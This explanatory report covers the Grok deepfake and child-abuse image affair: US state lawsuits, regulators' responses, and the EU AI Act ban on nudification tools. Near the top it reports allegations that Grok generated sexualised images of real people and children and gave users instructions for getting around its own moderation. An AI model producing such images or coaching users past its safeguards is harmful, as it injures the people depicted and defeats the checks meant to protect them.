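Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several standard protections, including adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and images, and independent evaluations, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026). Virginia goes further, alleging that Musk led a deliberate strategy of using sexual content to set Grok apart from its competitors. According to its complaint, as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The states also allege that Grok can still make such images and even gives users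 instructions for getting around its moderation.

The company says that it acted promptly when people misused Grok Imagine, and that its classifiers now check every prompt before Grok generates an image and every output afterwards. No court had ruled on the states' allegations when they filed.

According to Oregon's complaint, combined reports from xAI and X Corp to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected online child exploitation, rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise fits Oregon's account but does not prove it, because the totals are not limited to images made with Grok, and a company that detects more abuse will also report more.

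Oregon makes a different allegation that may be more damaging. It says that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since the beginning of 2025, but that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them, less than a tenth, because the rest lacked necessary information.

Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). The total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The Virginia Attorney General's Office says in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that it is seeking justice for "millions of Virginians" with accounts on X. At the maximum rate, a million violations would cost $2.5 billion, though the court may well count far fewer. Both states also want injunctions and the return of illegal profits. SpaceX had warned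 investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was weighing legal action, according to Stanciuc.

Several individuals and one American city had gone to court much earlier:

- Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January over the images of her.
- Three teenagers from Tennessee sued on 16 March. They allege that a user had Grok turn pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge, and they want damages and an immediate ban on such output.
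- The city of Baltimore sued on 25 March, alleging breaches of consumer-protection law.
- Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued on 3 June for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to make fake sexualised images of her.

xAI has gone to court too. In July it sued a user whom it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). This fits its view that users are to blame, but winning the case would not show that the safeguards were adequate.

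### Who got results, and how fast

X announced its main restrictions on 9 and 14 January, before any formal investigation could have got far. Ofcom's deadline fell on 9 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 11 January, and California announced its investigation on 14 January. Outsiders cannot tell which of these led X to act, or whether bad publicity mattered more. The Philippines was perhaps the country that most clearly won a concession of its own, since its block came after X's announcement and ended with a further promise from xAI.

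The formal proceedings have been much slower. Apparently only Canada's has produced a finding. Ofcom was still investigating on 2 December, and there is no public sign that the ICO, the Irish authority or the Paris judges have finished. Some of the delay is due process, because a regulator has to gather evidence and hear the company before it can impose a large fine. The three Asian governments acted within days, but they accepted promises without establishing whether the companies had broken the law.

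For standalone Grok, the British data-protection case may matter more than Ofcom's or the Commission's. The ICO seems to be the only regulator in Europe formally investigating xAI itself, and its powers do not depend on whether a user shares a generated picture.

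## How the affair changed the rules for generative AI

The Commission and Ofcom both had trouble applying the laws in force in January to standalone Grok. An EU ban has covered it more directly since 2 December 2026. The ban, added to the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence), prohibits AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, even if nobody publishes the results. But it probably does not cover most of the pictures that started the affair, because they showed people in bikinis and underwear rather than naked.

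### What the ban prohibits

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Companies may not offer such systems, and deployers may not use them. A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material as the EU's 2011 directive defines it, with exceptions for work such as police investigations and safety testing.

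"Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The law expressly excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal these parts, and it gives clothes try-on apps as an example of a lawful use. An edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini is therefore outside the ban, but one that puts her in transparent clothing may be covered. Bikini edits of children may also fall outside the prohibition on CSAM. The DSA is broader because it also covers harm from lawful pictures.

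A company that builds a tool for making intimate images of real people breaks the ban unless it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Offering a general image tool like Grok is illegal if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and non-consensual intimate images or CSAM are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes.

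The law's examples of safeguards include removing such material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and generated images, and detecting abusive users. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The company must also correct misuse that it notices or that people report.

Reuters' January tests suggest how a regulator might apply this, since Grok produced sexualised images for most prompts that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused. But Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that users can also get around the filters of OpenAI and Google. Regulators will have to decide how much circumvention a company may tolerate. The Commission has published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

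The ban on use applies only to deployers who set out to make the forbidden material. Under the AI Act, people acting in a purely private capacity are not deployers, so digitally undressing a colleague for one's own amusement is a matter for national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, slightly more than the DSA's 6%, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the ban against AI systems built into a very large platform, and against most systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. It is therefore responsible for Grok on X, and probably for standalone Grok as well, since xAI makes both the model and the app. National authorities enforce the ban against most other providers.

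The law makes X's DSA risk assessment the starting point for judging Grok on X. But information gathered under one of the two laws can be used in a case under the other only if the company agrees, so the AI Office would probably have to ask again for documents on Grok that X has already given the Commission. The ban has applied only since December, so it cannot be used to punish anyone for the pictures from New Year 2026.

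### How far Grok prompted the ban

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, six weeks before the wave of images, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments were mainly meant to simplify the law and postpone parts of it. In mid-January, during the affair, Parliament announced that it would push for a ban on nudification apps, Eunews (2026) reported.

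Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, was not convinced at first. She replied to four members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Parliament's committees nevertheless backed their position by 101 votes to 9 on 18 March. Parliament approved the final law on 16 June and the Council, which represents the national governments, on 29 June.

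The passages explaining the ban mention nudification apps but not Grok. Köver points out that these apps had been spreading for years and had caused repeated scandals, but Grok drew the most public attention. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw a gap in the law and a chance to fill it with the amendments. The affair probably turned an old problem into a priority when a suitable bill was already under discussion. The test for general image tools also fits Grok well, because xAI did not sell it specifically as a nudification app.

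### ChatGPT's designation, and whether standalone Grok could follow

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which has largely the same duties as a very large online platform. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The company had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, more than three times the 45 million threshold.

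The Commission described ChatGPT as a hybrid service that answers questions and can search the internet to do so, according to TechCentral.ie's *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*. The DSA's heaviest duties can therefore apply to a chatbot outside any social network if it searches the web and has enough users. Those duties may not cover every picture such a chatbot makes. Someone who asks ChatGPT to alter a photograph is not searching for anything, and OpenAI could argue that image generation is a separate service. The Commission could reply that Article 34 also covers systems related to the search engine.

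Before the designation, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, "as Grok is", according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. This reasoning applies to Grok on X, which the Commission can regulate through X, but does not address Grok's separate website and app.

The Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether it has considered designating standalone Grok. Like ChatGPT, Grok can search the web, so the main obstacle to designation is probably its number of users. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. If that figure is worldwide, as seems likely, more than half of them would have to be in the EU for Grok to reach the threshold.

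### The changes in Britain

Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threatening to, was already a crime in Britain, even if the image was made with AI. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an image or ask for one, as Ofcom explained that week. Parliament had passed the new offence before the affair, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, though the affair may have brought it into force sooner. The offence is aimed at users and does not itself require chatbot companies to build in safeguards.

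Britain and the United States have also begun to require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored*, a 2026 study by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The EU has no fixed deadline.

Ofcom said in February that the separate question of whether to put chatbots under fuller online-safety duties was for the government and Parliament. The technology secretary had told a parliamentary committee on 3 December 2025, before the wave of images, that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

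### One photograph, three routes

Suppose a man in Germany uses AI to turn a colleague's holiday photograph into a realistic nude without her consent. The EU laws that apply depend on the tool he picks:

| Route | Law on making the picture | Law on spreading it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Grok account, in a public reply on X | AI Act ban, if Grok's safeguards are inadequate; GDPR | DSA: X must assess and limit the risk, and deal with reports of the picture | AI Office (ban), Commission (DSA risk duties), data-protection authorities |
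| Standalone Grok, in private | AI Act ban, on the same test; GDPR | None until he shares it; then it depends on where he posts it | AI Office, data-protection authorities |
| A small offshore nudification site | AI Act ban, because this is the site's purpose; GDPR | DSA: the site need only deal with reports of illegal content; very large app stores and search engines must limit the risks of leading users to it | National AI authorities, data-protection authorities, Commission (large app stores and search engines) |

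If he asks for a bikini instead, the AI Act ban does not apply to any of the three. The DSA still covers the public reply on X, but standalone Grok and the offshore site are covered mainly by data-protection law, which is weak against the offshore site in practice. Companies outside the EU are supposed to appoint a representative in the EU, but Shultz and colleagues note that authorities can rarely enforce this, and the operators are often anonymous.

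In Britain, a man who asked for the nude would commit the new offence whichever tool he used. The companies' duties would still differ, because Ofcom has limited powers over images made in private.

### Did Europe need a new ban?

Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. She argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company that deliberately neglects safety may well ignore a new law too unless it expects to be punished. She also fears that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA here, the law will achieve little against more disputed harms such as disinformation and addictive design.

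Supporters of a ban reply that the DSA mainly deals with how such pictures spread on platforms, as AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, the DSA can reach an AI tool inside a large social network but does little against separate nudification apps. Virkkunen had adopted this view by December, when she said that removing content after the harm was "not nearly enough".

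For Grok on X, Vergnolle has the better argument. X already had to assess the editing function before launch, and the DSA covers the bikini pictures that the new ban leaves out. But stricter enforcement would not extend the DSA's risk duties to a small website, and it might not extend them to standalone Grok, so the ban adds most in those two cases.

Shultz and colleagues provide some evidence about the small sites. In late September they used Google to search 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. The sites were known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and covert photographs of women. They found results for 50 members, 46 of them women, and concluded that deepfake pornography depicts or is associated with about one in six women MEPs.

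"Associated with" covers several kinds of search result. The search found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight MEPs, all women, or roughly one in 35 female MEPs. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification app. For 37, Google still listed a page whose content was gone or might never have existed. Some members were in more than one group.

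According to the study, most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites outside the DSA's strongest duties. Its search cannot establish this because it covered only such sites and not X, where Grok posted millions of sexualised images in a few days. Still, small sites are clearly a large part of the problem. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that the ten most visited nudification sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

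Nine of those ten sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. To avoid harming anyone, the reporters uploaded an AI-generated photograph of a nonexistent person. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. This does not prove a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people. But the sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent, which is not reliable evidence of consent.

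NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one site that seemed to have been taken down was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Her warning is fair, but the first day is too early to call the ban a failure.

The authorities may struggle to reach the operators, so it may work better to put pressure on the companies that bring them visitors. On 2 December the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. Shultz and colleagues also want new duties for payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, and automatic removal of seized sites from search results. Searches for ten MEPs still returned pages from a deepfake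 site that had been seized nearly four months earlier.

National authorities enforce the ban for most of these sites, and they are not equally ready. Köver reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new positions for its work under the AI Act. In late November, 81 MEPs raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).
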